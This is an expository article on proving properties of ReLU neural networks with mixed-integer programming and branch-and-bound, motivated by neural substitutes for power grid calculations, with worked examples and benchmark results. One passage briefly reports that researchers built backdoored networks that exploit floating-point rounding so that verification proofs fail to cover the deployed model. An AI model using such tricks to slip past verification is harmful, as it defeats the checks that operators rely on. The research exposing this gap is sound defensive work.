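# Formal verification of neural networks by mixed-integer programming and branch-and-bound, with applications to power system models

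## Neural networks, power grids and the verification question

Formal verification of a neural network means proving that a trained network satisfies a stated property for every input in some region, or finding an input that violates it. The goal comes from software and hardware verification. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, date the first method for neural networks to 2001, and it handled only simple networks with one hidden layer. Researchers could verify non-trivial networks from around 2017, when they began to exploit the structure of one common type of neuron. Since then, the two main approaches for networks of that type have been to use a general solver for mixed-integer programs, or to run a purpose-built branch-and-bound search that uses fast estimates of what each layer can output.

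These methods suit power grids because engineers train neural networks to replace slow grid calculations, and operators who rely on those networks need to know how large the errors can be.

### Networks and what a test can show

A feed-forward network turns a list of numbers, the input x, into another list, the output y, by passing it through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the result. Write Wₖ for the weights of layer k and bₖ for its biases. Starting from z₀ = x, each hidden layer computes

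ẑₖ = Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ, and then zₖ = max(ẑₖ, 0).

The function max(z, 0) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves a positive number unchanged (the neuron is active) and turns a negative one into zero (the neuron is inactive). The output layer usually applies only weights and biases. The ReLUs make the network piecewise linear, which means that the input space is divided into regions with flat sides and the network is a linear function plus a constant within each region. Without the ReLUs, one such function would describe the network over the entire input space.

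Bunel and colleagues use a toy network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons, a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0). The output is y = −a − b, and the task is to prove that y is always greater than −5.

In a real network, a training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a finite set of samples. The developer then measures average accuracy on other samples held back for the test. Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022), in *Closing the Loop*, a paper on trustworthy machine learning for power systems, call this accuracy a purely statistical quantity that gives no information about behaviour at unseen points. Even as a statistic, it holds only if future inputs resemble the test set.

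Testing more samples doesn't fix this. Stiasny and colleagues point out that dividing each of ten inputs into ten parts already requires 10 billion evaluations, and a power grid model may have hundreds of inputs. Even then, bad behaviour can occur between the samples. A network can score very well on held-out photographs and still have adversarial examples, which are slightly changed inputs that make it give a wrong answer. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph in which altering one pixel switches a network's classification of a traffic light from red to green.

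### The question in formal terms

Let f be the network, C a bounded set of inputs (the input domain), and P a property of the output. The verification question is whether

for all x in C, P(f(x)) holds.

In the simplest case P is a linear inequality, such as cᵀf(x) > b, where c and b are constants. Bunel and colleagues add a layer to the network that computes the margin g(x) = cᵀf(x) − b. The property holds exactly when the minimum of g over C is positive, so verifying it becomes an optimisation problem. If the minimum is zero or negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample. An upper limit on an output can be verified the same way, by checking that the output's maximum over C is below the limit. If several inequalities must all hold, the smallest of their margins must be positive throughout C.

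For the toy network, the margin is y + 5. Since y = −|x₁ + x₂|, the lowest value of y is −4, at the corner where both inputs are 2 and at the opposite corner. The minimum margin is 1, so the property is true.

How useful a proof is depends on the choice of C. A local domain is a small box around one sample, in which each input may move by at most some ε. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) consider a classifier with outputs y₁ for "safe" and y₂ for "unsafe". They take an operating point that the network classifies as safe and minimise y₁ − y₂ over the box around it. A positive minimum proves that no input in the box changes the label. A global domain is the whole operating range, for instance every combination of electricity demands between their minimum and maximum values. Global proofs are far more useful to an operator, because local proofs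 around even a thousand samples leave nearly all of a high-dimensional operating range uncovered. They are also usually far harder, because more neurons can switch state over a wide domain.

Proofs for individual samples can be combined into a score called adversarial accuracy, which is the share of samples that the network classifies correctly and for which no input within ε changes the label. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as ε grows. A label change within ε isn't always a network error, because the label should change if the grid itself passes from safe to unsafe there.

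Problems in the field's annual competition take much this form. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define an instance as a network, conditions on its input and output, and a time limit. The specification describes a counterexample, so a tool proves the property by showing that none exists. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

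### Soundness and completeness

That penalty encourages soundness, which means that a verifier never certifies a false property. A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", typically because it works with a larger set of outputs than the network can produce.

In the toy network, for example, the sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a and b each lie between 0 and 4. Plain interval arithmetic therefore gives y ≥ −8. This bound is correct but too weak to prove y > −5, because interval arithmetic does not use the fact that a and b are never both positive.

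In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only a fraction of its queries, as Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) note in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. Unlike an incomplete verifier, it can resolve more of them if given more time. Authors also define completeness differently. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the property is true. By that definition, a counterexample search that returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete, but it is unsound, so its "true" answers guarantee nothing.

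Szász and colleagues also raise the deeper objection that soundness normally refers to the network as a mathematical function of real numbers, whereas a computer runs it in floating-point arithmetic, with rounding at each step. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision. The order of additions also affects the result, and it can vary with the hardware and from run to run. A proof about the ideal network therefore need not cover the deployed one, and Szász and colleagues build networks with backdoors that exploit the difference. This is probably a small worry for a network that nobody has tampered with and a property that holds by a wide margin, but it matters when the margin is thin. Under the 2026 competition's rule for such cases, a counterexample whose output meets the specification only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earns its points but cannot overturn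 another tool's proof.

### Linear programs, mixed-integer programs and branch-and-bound

A linear program is the problem of minimizing a linear cost subject to linear constraints. Good algorithms solve very large ones quickly. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some variables to be whole numbers, often just 0 or 1. Power engineers use MILPs constantly, for example to decide which generators to switch on, because each generator is either on or off. A ReLU also has two states, so a MILP can represent it using a 0/1 variable that records which state it is in.

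*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) describes the standard way to solve a MILP. The solver first drops the requirement that certain variables be whole numbers. This gives a relaxation, an easier problem that allows more solutions than the original, so its minimum can't be higher than the original minimum. If the relaxed solution already meets the dropped requirement, it is also optimal for the original problem. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver picks one of those variables with a fractional value, say 0.4, and branches into two subproblems, one with the variable at most 0 and the other with it at least 1. It then repeats the process on each subproblem.

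The solver uses two bounds to limit the size of the resulting tree. The best feasible solution found so far gives an upper bound on the minimum, and the relaxations give a lower bound. If a subproblem's lower bound is no better than the best solution's value, the solver can discard that whole branch. The optimality gap is the distance between the best solution's value and the lowest remaining bound. When it reaches zero, the answer is exact and the lower bound serves as the certificate, as *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks* (2020) puts it. Solvers often stop slightly earlier, and commercial ones accept relative gaps of between 0.01% and 0.0001% by default, according to Hoen and Gleixner.

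Verification doesn't always require closing the optimality gap. If the solver is minimising the margin g, an actual input with a negative margin is a counterexample, and a positive lower bound over all remaining subproblems proves the property, even if the exact minimum remains unknown. The gap matters when the aim is a number, such as the largest error a network can make. If the solver runs out of time, the true value lies between the worst case found and the proved bound, and only the bound is a guarantee.

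Branch-and-bound doesn't require a MILP solver. Bunel and colleagues treat it as a general scheme in which one can vary how to split, how to compute bounds and which subproblem to take next. On the toy network, a single split is enough. If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, then b = 0 and a is at most 4, so y ≥ −4. If the sum is zero or less, the roles of a and b swap and the bound is the same. Interval arithmetic, which failed on the whole domain, therefore succeeds on each half. One can also split the input domain by cutting the range of one input in two. Bunel and colleagues find this natural for networks with few inputs but often inadequate for large networks with many inputs. To compute bounds, a verifier can solve a linear program at each step or use a method that needs less computation, such as passing linear bounds through the layers.

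### Why exact verification is hard

A neuron is unstable if the input domain does not fix its state. A network with n unstable neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, with a linear program to solve for each. For n = 100, that is up to about 10³⁰ linear programs.

There is good reason to think that no method can always avoid the enumeration. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies given linear constraints on the input and output of a ReLU network. Membership in NP is easy to show, because anyone can run a candidate input through the network and check the constraints. The proof of hardness shows that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three true-or-false statements to hold, and the problem is to decide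 whether some assignment satisfies every clause.

The encoding is short. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For a clause with statements q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. The formula 1 − q handles negation. A last neuron adds up the results for all m clauses, and the output constraint requires the sum to equal m. An input that meets the constraint is a solution to the logic puzzle, so a fast method for every ReLU network would be a fast method for 3-SAT, and nobody knows one.

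Network inputs are continuous, so the proof also has to force each of them towards 0 or 1. The construction that Katz and colleagues print for this purpose mistakenly allows the value 0.5. The theorem still holds, because the error is easy to fix. For an input q between 0 and 1, requiring q − max(0, 2q − 1) to equal zero leaves only q = 0 and q = 1.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. Katz and colleagues observe that in practice a search can often ignore many of the ReLUs, and every practical verifier depends on problems being easier than the worst case in ways like this. But a network's size alone cannot guarantee that a verifier will finish in reasonable time. A counterexample is a single input that anyone can check quickly, while a proof that none exists may have to account for a huge tree of cases.

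### The grid and its optimisation problems

A power grid can be modeled as a graph. Its nodes are buses, the points where generators, loads (the consumers of power) and lines connect, and its edges are transmission lines and transformers. The voltage at each bus has a magnitude and an angle. The angle describes the timing of the bus's alternating wave relative to the other buses. These angles largely determine how active power, the kind that does useful work, flows along the lines. Operators choose how much each generator produces, but physical laws determine how the power divides among the lines.

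Power supply and demand must balance at every moment, so models designate one bus as the slack bus. *Algorithms for Optimal AC Power Flow in the Presence of Renewable Sources* (2018) gives the usual convention, in which the slack bus has a fixed voltage, serves as the reference for the other buses' angles, and has a generator whose output balances the grid. If all the other generators are set slightly too low, the slack generator has to make up the difference and may exceed its own limit.

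Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of finding the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's limits. The full version, AC-OPF, uses the real equations. Britto, Spina and colleagues (2026), in *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data*, write the active power flowing from bus i to bus k as

Pᵢₖ = |Vᵢ|² gᵢₖ − |Vᵢ||Vₖ| (gᵢₖ cos(θᵢ − θₖ) + bᵢₖ sin(θᵢ − θₖ)),

where |V| is voltage magnitude, θ is voltage angle, and g and b are electrical constants of the line. A similar equation governs reactive power, which oscillates between equipment and grid and is closely tied to voltage. The solution must also respect the limits on generators, voltages, line loadings and angle differences. Products of voltages, sines and cosines make the problem non-convex, so a solver can settle on a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood. In the worst case AC-OPF is NP-hard. Ordinary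 cases are kinder, and Britto and colleagues report that several solvers handle networks of up to about 10,000 buses in minutes, provided a solution exists.

DC-OPF is the linear approximation. Despite the name it has nothing to do with direct current. It neglects line resistance, sets every voltage magnitude to its nominal value, and replaces the sine of each angle difference by the angle itself. The flow becomes

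Pᵢₖ = (θᵢ − θₖ) / xᵢₖ,

where xᵢₖ is the reactance of the line, its opposition to alternating current. With linear generator costs the whole problem is then a linear program. Chatzivasileiadis (2018), in *Optimization in Modern Power Systems*, a set of lecture notes, puts the limit of good accuracy at an angle difference of about 30 degrees, where the sine is 0.5 and the angle in radians is 0.524. Electricity markets use DC-OPF well beyond that point. Operators therefore have to check its results against the AC equations and adjust the generators if a line or a voltage is out of bounds.

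For reliability, most power systems operate under N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any one component considered. Engineers call each such loss a contingency. Operators must therefore repeat the calculation for the intact grid for every contingency they consider.

### Why operators want neural substitutes, and what could go wrong

The list of contingencies to check can be long. *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation with Topology-Aware Gated Graph Neural Networks* (2025) cites a figure from the Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which runs much of the grid in the central United States, of more than 10,000 contingency cases every five minutes on a 20,000-bus model, or over 120,000 AC power flow solutions an hour. Wind and solar power add to the computation because their uncertain forecasts require many scenarios to be examined instead of one. They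 also require more frequent rescheduling, as Zhu, Xu and Sun (2026) stress in *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees*. A trained neural network computes its answer with a few matrix multiplications. It can classify an operating point as safe or unsafe, or act as an OPF proxy, which predicts the solution of an optimal power flow problem directly from the demands.

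Nothing in an ordinary neural network forces its output to obey the physics of the grid. *Test Time Training for AC Power Flow Surrogates* (2025) describes machine-learned substitutes for power flow solvers as fast but often inconsistent. High average accuracy offers little assurance when a network runs 120,000 calculations an hour, because a failure rate of one in 100,000 would still produce more than one failure an hour.

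Most of those failures might be harmless, but there is no reason to expect them to occur at random. The stressed conditions in which an operator most needs a correct answer may have the fewest training samples. A false alarm leads to some needless expense, while a missed overload can trip a line, and the loss of one line can spread through the network and end in a blackout. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis account for this asymmetry by having their classifier treat a tie between its two outputs as unsafe.

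For an OPF proxy, an operator would like a bound on the worst-case violation, the largest amount by which the neural network's prediction can break a grid limit over the whole input domain. Under the DC equations, a line flow is a linear function of the demands and the predicted generation, so finding its worst case has the same form as the verification question above. The AC equations include the sines and voltage products that the DC equations drop, so the question can't be written as a mixed-integer linear program without further approximation.

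## Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's mixed-integer verifier (2019)

In 2017 a general MILP solver looked like a poor tool for verifying neural networks. Katz and colleagues gave the commercial solver Gurobi eight simple queries about networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. Gurobi solved three of them in about a second each and timed out on the other five after four hours. Its logs showed that only the five that timed out required case splitting.

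Tjeng and colleagues used the same solver to verify image classifiers with thousands of ReLUs. They first posted the work in 2017, published it in 2019 and released the code as MIPVerify. Their queries were easier in one respect, because each covered only a small box around one image, but much of the gain came from how they formulated the problem before the solver started its search.

### Earlier solvers and encodings

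Katz and colleagues' own solver, Reluplex, answered all eight queries, the slowest in 93 seconds. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. The simplex method allows values that break some constraints and repairs them one by one. Reluplex does the same with ReLUs, letting a neuron's output temporarily differ from max(z, 0) and correcting it later. It splits a neuron into an active and an inactive case only after five such corrections. Reluplex proved that 42 of the collision-avoidance networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. Checking another property, about distant and slower aircraft, took about 110 hours of computation for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four more.

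Several groups had also encoded ReLU networks as MILPs. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, used the big-M method, a standard way to write an if-then condition in a MILP. A 0/1 variable switches a constraint off by adding to one side a constant M large enough that the constraint has no effect. They gave each neuron a single M, computed by interval arithmetic. On a handwritten-digit network with 200 hidden neurons, six of their ten queries timed out after an hour. They then computed smaller constants by solving small MILPs over two layers at a time, and had the solver branch on the early layers first. With those changes, only two queries timed out.

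### Encoding a ReLU

A ReLU neuron takes a number z and outputs y = max(z, 0). Suppose we already know bounds l ≤ z ≤ u that hold over the whole input domain. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is always inactive and y = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always active and y = z. Both equations are linear, so the MILP needs no 0/1 variable for the neuron in either case.

An unstable neuron has l < 0 < u. For each one, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

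y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The encoding is exact, as checking both values of a shows. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 gives y = 0. The second inequality then requires z ≤ 0, so this case covers exactly the inputs for which the neuron is inactive. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which holds because z ≥ l. If a = 1, the fourth inequality becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. Then y ≥ 0 requires z ≥ 0, and the third inequality becomes y ≤ u, which already holds. At z = 0, either value of a is allowed and both give y = 0.

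A branch-and-bound solver begins by relaxing a to any number between 0 and 1. For a given z, the two upper limits on y pull in opposite directions, since u·a rises with a while z − l(1 − a) falls. The largest possible y is where they meet, at a = (z − l)/(u − l), which gives

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). With y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, it encloses a triangle whose third corner is (0, 0). The graph of the ReLU runs along the two lower sides. The triangle is the convex hull of that graph, the smallest convex shape that contains it, so no other linear constraints on z and y alone could give a tighter relaxation.

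The triangle's area is u·|l|/2, so loosening either bound enlarges the set of false solutions. Cheng and colleagues' single constant M must be at least as large as both u and −l, which amounts to replacing the bounds with −M and M. Separate bounds therefore give a tighter relaxation when l and u differ in size. For a neuron whose input z lies between −1 and 10, the true output at z = 0 is 0, but the relaxation allows y to reach 0.91 with separate bounds and 5 with M = 10.

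Tjeng and colleagues combine these inequalities with the linear equations that connect one layer to the next to encode a whole network. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are all linear, so they need no 0/1 variables. The input domain must be a union of regions with flat sides, the simplest being a box around an image.

### A worked example

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons. The neurons receive

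z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = 2x₁ + x₂,

and the output is f = ReLU(z₂) − ReLU(z₁). The property to prove is f ≤ 1.5.

The network is small enough to solve by hand. If both neurons are active, f = z₂ − z₁ = x₁, which is at most 1. If only neuron 2 is active, f = z₂ = x₁ + z₁, and since z₁ ≤ 0 this is again at most 1. If neuron 2 is inactive, f can't be positive. The true maximum is therefore 1, and the property holds.

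For the MILP, the bounds are −2 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2 and −3 ≤ z₂ ≤ 3, so both neurons are unstable. The problem is to maximise y₂ − y₁ subject to

y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ z₁, y₁ ≤ 2a₁, y₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − a₁)

y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ z₂, y₂ ≤ 3a₂, y₂ ≤ z₂ + 3(1 − a₂).

The solver first relaxes a₁ and a₂. The relaxed maximum is 2, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. There z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, so the true neuron outputs are 0 and 1. But with a₂ = 2/3, both upper limits on y₂ equal 2, so y₂ can reach 2 in the relaxation instead of 1. Running the actual network on the same input gives f = 1. The true maximum therefore lies between 1 and 2, which is neither a proof nor a counterexample.

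If both pairs of bounds are replaced by ±10, the new bounds are still correct and the MILP has the same exact solution, but the relaxed maximum rises to 5.5. The relaxation allows y₂ = 5.5 at the same input with a₂ = 0.55, although neuron 2 can never output more than 3.

The solver then branches on neuron 2. With a₂ = 1, y₂ must equal z₂ and the relaxed maximum is 1. With a₂ = 0, y₂ must be 0 and the relaxed maximum is 0. Both are below 1.5, which proves the property. The larger bound, 1, also equals the value already found at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1, so the optimality gap is zero and the solver has found the exact maximum without branching on neuron 1.

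One split also suffices with the loose bounds, because fixing a₂ determines y₂ whatever the bounds were. The difference would show if the property were f ≤ 2. The tight relaxation proves that with no branching at all, and the loose one does not. In a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, most of them remain relaxed at any point in the search, and their errors add up. (Bound propagation, which the next section applies to this same network, avoids linear programs altogether.)

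### Finding tight bounds cheaply

Computing the bounds also takes time. The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which uses the ranges of the neurons in one layer to compute the widest range that each weighted sum in the next layer could have. The result is exact for the first hidden layer, because the network's inputs vary independently. In deeper layers it becomes loose, as it did on Bunel and colleagues' toy network.

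A slower method is to maximise and minimise z over the relaxed version of all the layers before it, which takes two linear programs for each neuron. One can go further and solve a MILP for each bound. If the solver stops early, its proved limit on the maximum is still a valid bound, though looser than the true maximum. Tjeng and colleagues make this point in disagreeing with Cheng and colleagues, who cautioned that such a MILP gives a correct bound only if the solver finishes.

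Their own method, progressive bounds tightening, uses linear programs only for neurons that interval arithmetic cannot show to be stable. For each neuron, the verifier first computes an upper bound by interval arithmetic. If this is zero or less, the neuron is inactive and the verifier moves on. Otherwise it computes a lower bound, and if that is zero or more, the neuron is active. If neither bound shows the neuron to be stable, the verifier solves linear programs to tighten them, checking again after each one. It can stop as soon as the neuron is known to be stable, because a tighter bound would not change the neuron's equation.

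Suppose the example network has a further neuron that receives f − 2.5. Intervals give f ≤ 3, so the neuron's input could reach 0.5 and the neuron looks unstable. The linear program gives f ≤ 2, so the input is at most −0.5. The neuron is therefore inactive, and the MILP needs one fewer 0/1 variable. If the neuron received f − 3.5 instead, intervals alone would show that it is inactive.

Tjeng and colleagues also compute all bounds over the restricted input domain, the box around the image in question, instead of over every possible image. The verifier must recompute the bounds for each new image, but many neurons that switch state somewhere in the space of all images are stable within one small box.

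### The maximum and the choice of label

A classifier picks the label with the largest output, so the verification query contains a maximum. Tjeng and colleagues use the solver to search for an allowed input at which the true label's output is smaller than the largest of the other outputs.

To encode y = max(x₁, …, xₘ), with bounds lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ, the verifier first discards every candidate that can't win. If the highest of the lower bounds is 2, for instance, an output that never exceeds 1.5 is out of the running. Each remaining candidate gets a 0/1 variable aᵢ, and exactly one of these must be 1. The constraints are y ≥ xᵢ and

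y ≤ xᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)(U₋ᵢ − lᵢ),

where U₋ᵢ is the largest upper bound among the other candidates. When aᵢ = 1, the two constraints give y = xᵢ. When aᵢ = 0, the right-hand side is at least U₋ᵢ, so the constraint has no effect. The same encoding handles max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of a group of values.

The verifier can also find the smallest change to an image that alters its label, instead of fixing the size of the box. The MILP then minimizes the distance between the original and changed images, and the smallest such distance is called the minimum adversarial distortion. If distance is measured as the largest change to any single pixel, the objective needs no further 0/1 variables.

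### Testing the improvements

Tjeng and colleagues removed the improvements one at a time to measure how much each contributed. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and allowed each pixel to change by up to ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They limited the final search to 1,200 seconds per image but did not limit the time spent computing bounds.

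| Version | Computing bounds (s) | Search (s) | Total (s) | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 0% |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 0% |
| No restricted input domain | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 0.47% |
| No asymmetric bounds | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 3.00% |

The times are means per image. Progressive tightening only halves the time, because without it the verifier still reaches an equally strong formulation, but more slowly. Restricting the domain has a much larger effect. Without the restriction, the search took about 700 times as long, although the verifier could reuse much of its work on the bounds after an initial 3,593 seconds, which the table excludes.

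With symmetric bounds, the verifier was about 1,300 times slower and spent 97% of its time computing bounds rather than searching. This is probably because looser triangles in the early layers make more neurons in the later layers look unstable, so the verifier has more and larger linear programs to solve. Three of the four earlier MILP verifiers, including Cheng and colleagues', used symmetric bounds, so Tjeng and colleagues infer that their own would be several orders of magnitude faster than those three. The comparison is indirect because none of the four had public code.

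On small digit networks, MIPVerify found the minimum adversarial distortion between 100 and 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, but this comparison is also somewhat indirect because the Reluplex times came from another group's paper. In the same experiment, the best guaranteed lower limit from the incomplete verifiers was less than half the true minimum distortion. At that ratio, a network that is robust to changes of 0.1 would get a certificate only for changes of at most about 0.05.

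The verifier's performance also depends on the solver. With Gurobi, it resolved every image for the small convolutional network. With the open-source solver Cbc, it took five times as long and left about 0.5% of images undecided. With GLPK, also open-source, it left almost 4% undecided.

### Exact error rates, and a small network that resisted

The main result is for the same convolutional network, which has 4,804 ReLUs and misclassifies 1.89% of the unperturbed test images. Tjeng and colleagues showed that its adversarial error (100% minus its adversarial accuracy) is exactly 4.38% at ε = 0.1, by finding either a counterexample or a proof of robustness for each of the 10,000 test images. This was the first exact adversarial error determined for an MNIST classifier, and computing it took about ten hours on eight processors.

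Before that, only lower and upper bounds on the number were known. A strong attack called projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, had found adversarial examples for 4.11% of images, and an incomplete verifier had proved that the error was at most 5.82%. The attack missed 27 of the 438 vulnerable images. The gap was larger on a network of the same design trained and tested at ε = 0.4, where the attack found 39.22% and the true figure was 48.98%. The attack tended to miss images whose nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the box.

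The largest network was a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At ε = 8/255 the solver timed out on only 0.31% of the images, which put the adversarial error between 77.29% and 77.60%. But the network misclassifies 72.93% of the images even when they are unchanged, and those images need no proof. The solver timed out on about 1.1% of the images that the network classifies correctly.

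A much smaller network, with a single hidden layer of 500 ReLUs and a test error of 4.18% on digit classification, was far harder to verify. The solver timed out on 16.45% of the images, so the adversarial error could be between 14.36% and 30.81%. An incomplete verifier suited to this network's training method had certified 372 of the images on which MIPVerify timed out. Combining the two verifiers' results would lower the upper bound only to about 27%.

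| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Wrong labels ruled out (of 9) | Mean time (s) | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, trained on a provable bound | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.38% |
| Small convolutional, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 | 4.21–7.21% |
| Large convolutional, trained on a provable bound | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 | 2.73–2.74% |
| One hidden layer, trained on a provable bound | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.4 | 14.36–30.81% |
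| Residual (CIFAR-10), trained on a provable bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15.2 | 77.29–77.60% |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, and so the same number of ReLUs, but were trained differently. The one with four and a half times as many unstable neurons took nearly 40 times as long to verify, so the total number of ReLUs doesn't determine the time. Tjeng and colleagues conclude that the time depends on how many neurons the verifier can't prove stable and how many wrong labels it can't rule out from the bounds alone.

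The residual network has six times as many unstable neurons as the 500-unit network, so even the number of unstable neurons does not fully explain the contrast between the two. But they make up only 1.8% of the residual network's neurons, against 60% in the 500-unit network. When nearly every neuron has a fixed state, the network is almost linear inside the box and the relaxation is probably close to exact. Bounds alone also eliminated about seven of the nine wrong labels for the residual network and none for the 500-unit network. As a result, the solver needed at most three nodes of the search tree for 95% of the residual network's images, but more than 17,000 for one in ten of the 500-unit network's images.

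Training and pruning can change these numbers. Tjeng and colleagues pruned the 500-unit network by setting the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and a quarter of its output-layer weights to zero. The test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, while the mean verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds and the upper limit on the adversarial error fell from 30.81% to 18.26%. The pruned network is clearly easier to check, but these results don't show that it is more robust, because its adversarial error lies between 15.03% and 18.26% and the original network's could lie in that range too.

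These experiments established that, with the right formulation, a complete verifier can compute exact robustness figures for whole test sets and for convolutional networks. The networks had been trained to be robust, except for ordinarily trained ones with 40 and 60 hidden neurons. Each query also covered only a small box around one image. When Tjeng and colleagues widened the box, the number of unstable neurons rose for every network they tried, and for the small convolutional network it jumped as soon as ε passed 0.102, just beyond the value used in training. The results are therefore weak evidence about global domains such as the full operating range of a power grid. The figures are also exact only if the solver's arithmetic is reliable, and Szász and colleagues warn that MILP solvers may use heuristics that break soundness.

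### Stronger formulations and their cost

The triangle is the best possible relaxation if we consider only that z lies between l and u. But z is a weighted sum of several inputs, and the four inequalities ignore which inputs produced it. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple case with z = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and both inputs between 0 and 1. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows values up to 0.25. The error can grow with the number of inputs. If a neuron adds up 100 inputs between −1 and 1, with half at 1 and half at −1, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows values up to 50.

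Anderson and colleagues worked out all the inequalities needed for the tightest relaxation of a single neuron over a box. There is one for each subset of the neuron's inputs. For neuron 2 in the worked example, the subset that contains only x₂ gives

y₂ ≤ x₂ + 1 + a₂.

This inequality is valid for both values of a₂. If a₂ = 0, then y₂ = 0 and the right-hand side is never negative. If a₂ = 1, the right-hand side is x₂ + 2, which is at least 2x₁ + x₂. The inequality excludes the earlier relaxed solution, which had x₂ = −1, a₂ = 2/3 and y₂ = 2, because the right-hand side is only 2/3 there. Adding it lowers the relaxed maximum from 2 to exactly 1.5, which proves the property without branching, but with no margin.

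A neuron with n inputs has 2ⁿ subsets of inputs, each with its own inequality, so Anderson and colleagues don't include them all from the start. They begin with the usual four inequalities, solve the relaxation, and add only the inequality that the solution violates most. Finding that inequality takes time proportional to n. An equally strong formulation avoids the long list by giving each neuron its own copy of its inputs, but the number of variables then grows with the product of the widths of neighbouring layers and soon becomes hard to manage.

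They tested these versions on an ordinarily trained digit network with 692 ReLUs, using 100 queries, ε = 0.1 and a 30-minute limit. The average time (a geometric mean) was 174 seconds with the added inequalities, 890 with the copied inputs and 1,233 with the standard encoding, which timed out on 79 queries. They then trained the same architecture with a penalty on large weights, which raised the share of stable neurons from 28% to 73%. The averages fell to 9 seconds with the added inequalities and 435 with the standard encoding. Stronger inequalities and more stable neurons therefore help in combination. However, the network is small, and relaxing each neuron as tightly as possible does not give the tightest relaxation of the whole network.

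Anderson and colleagues also found that Tjeng and colleagues' encoding of the maximum is looser than necessary because it bounds each candidate separately. Suppose two candidates are 5x and 5x + 0.1, with x between 0 and 1. The second is always larger, but their separate ranges, 0 to 5 and 0.1 to 5.1, overlap almost completely. Anderson and colleagues compute the constants from the differences between the candidates' weights, which accounts for both candidates depending on the same x.

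A tighter formulation isn't always faster, because a larger linear program takes longer to solve at every node of the search tree. Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, compromise by dividing each neuron's inputs into groups and treating the sum over each group as a single input. One group gives the standard encoding, and one group per input gives the tightest relaxation of the neuron. Using intermediate numbers of groups, they solved 25% more problems within an hour than with the standard encoding, and solved them 2.2 times faster on average. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021) keeps Anderson and colleagues' relaxation but replaces the general solver with a purpose-built method that works with a small active set of the inequalities at a time.

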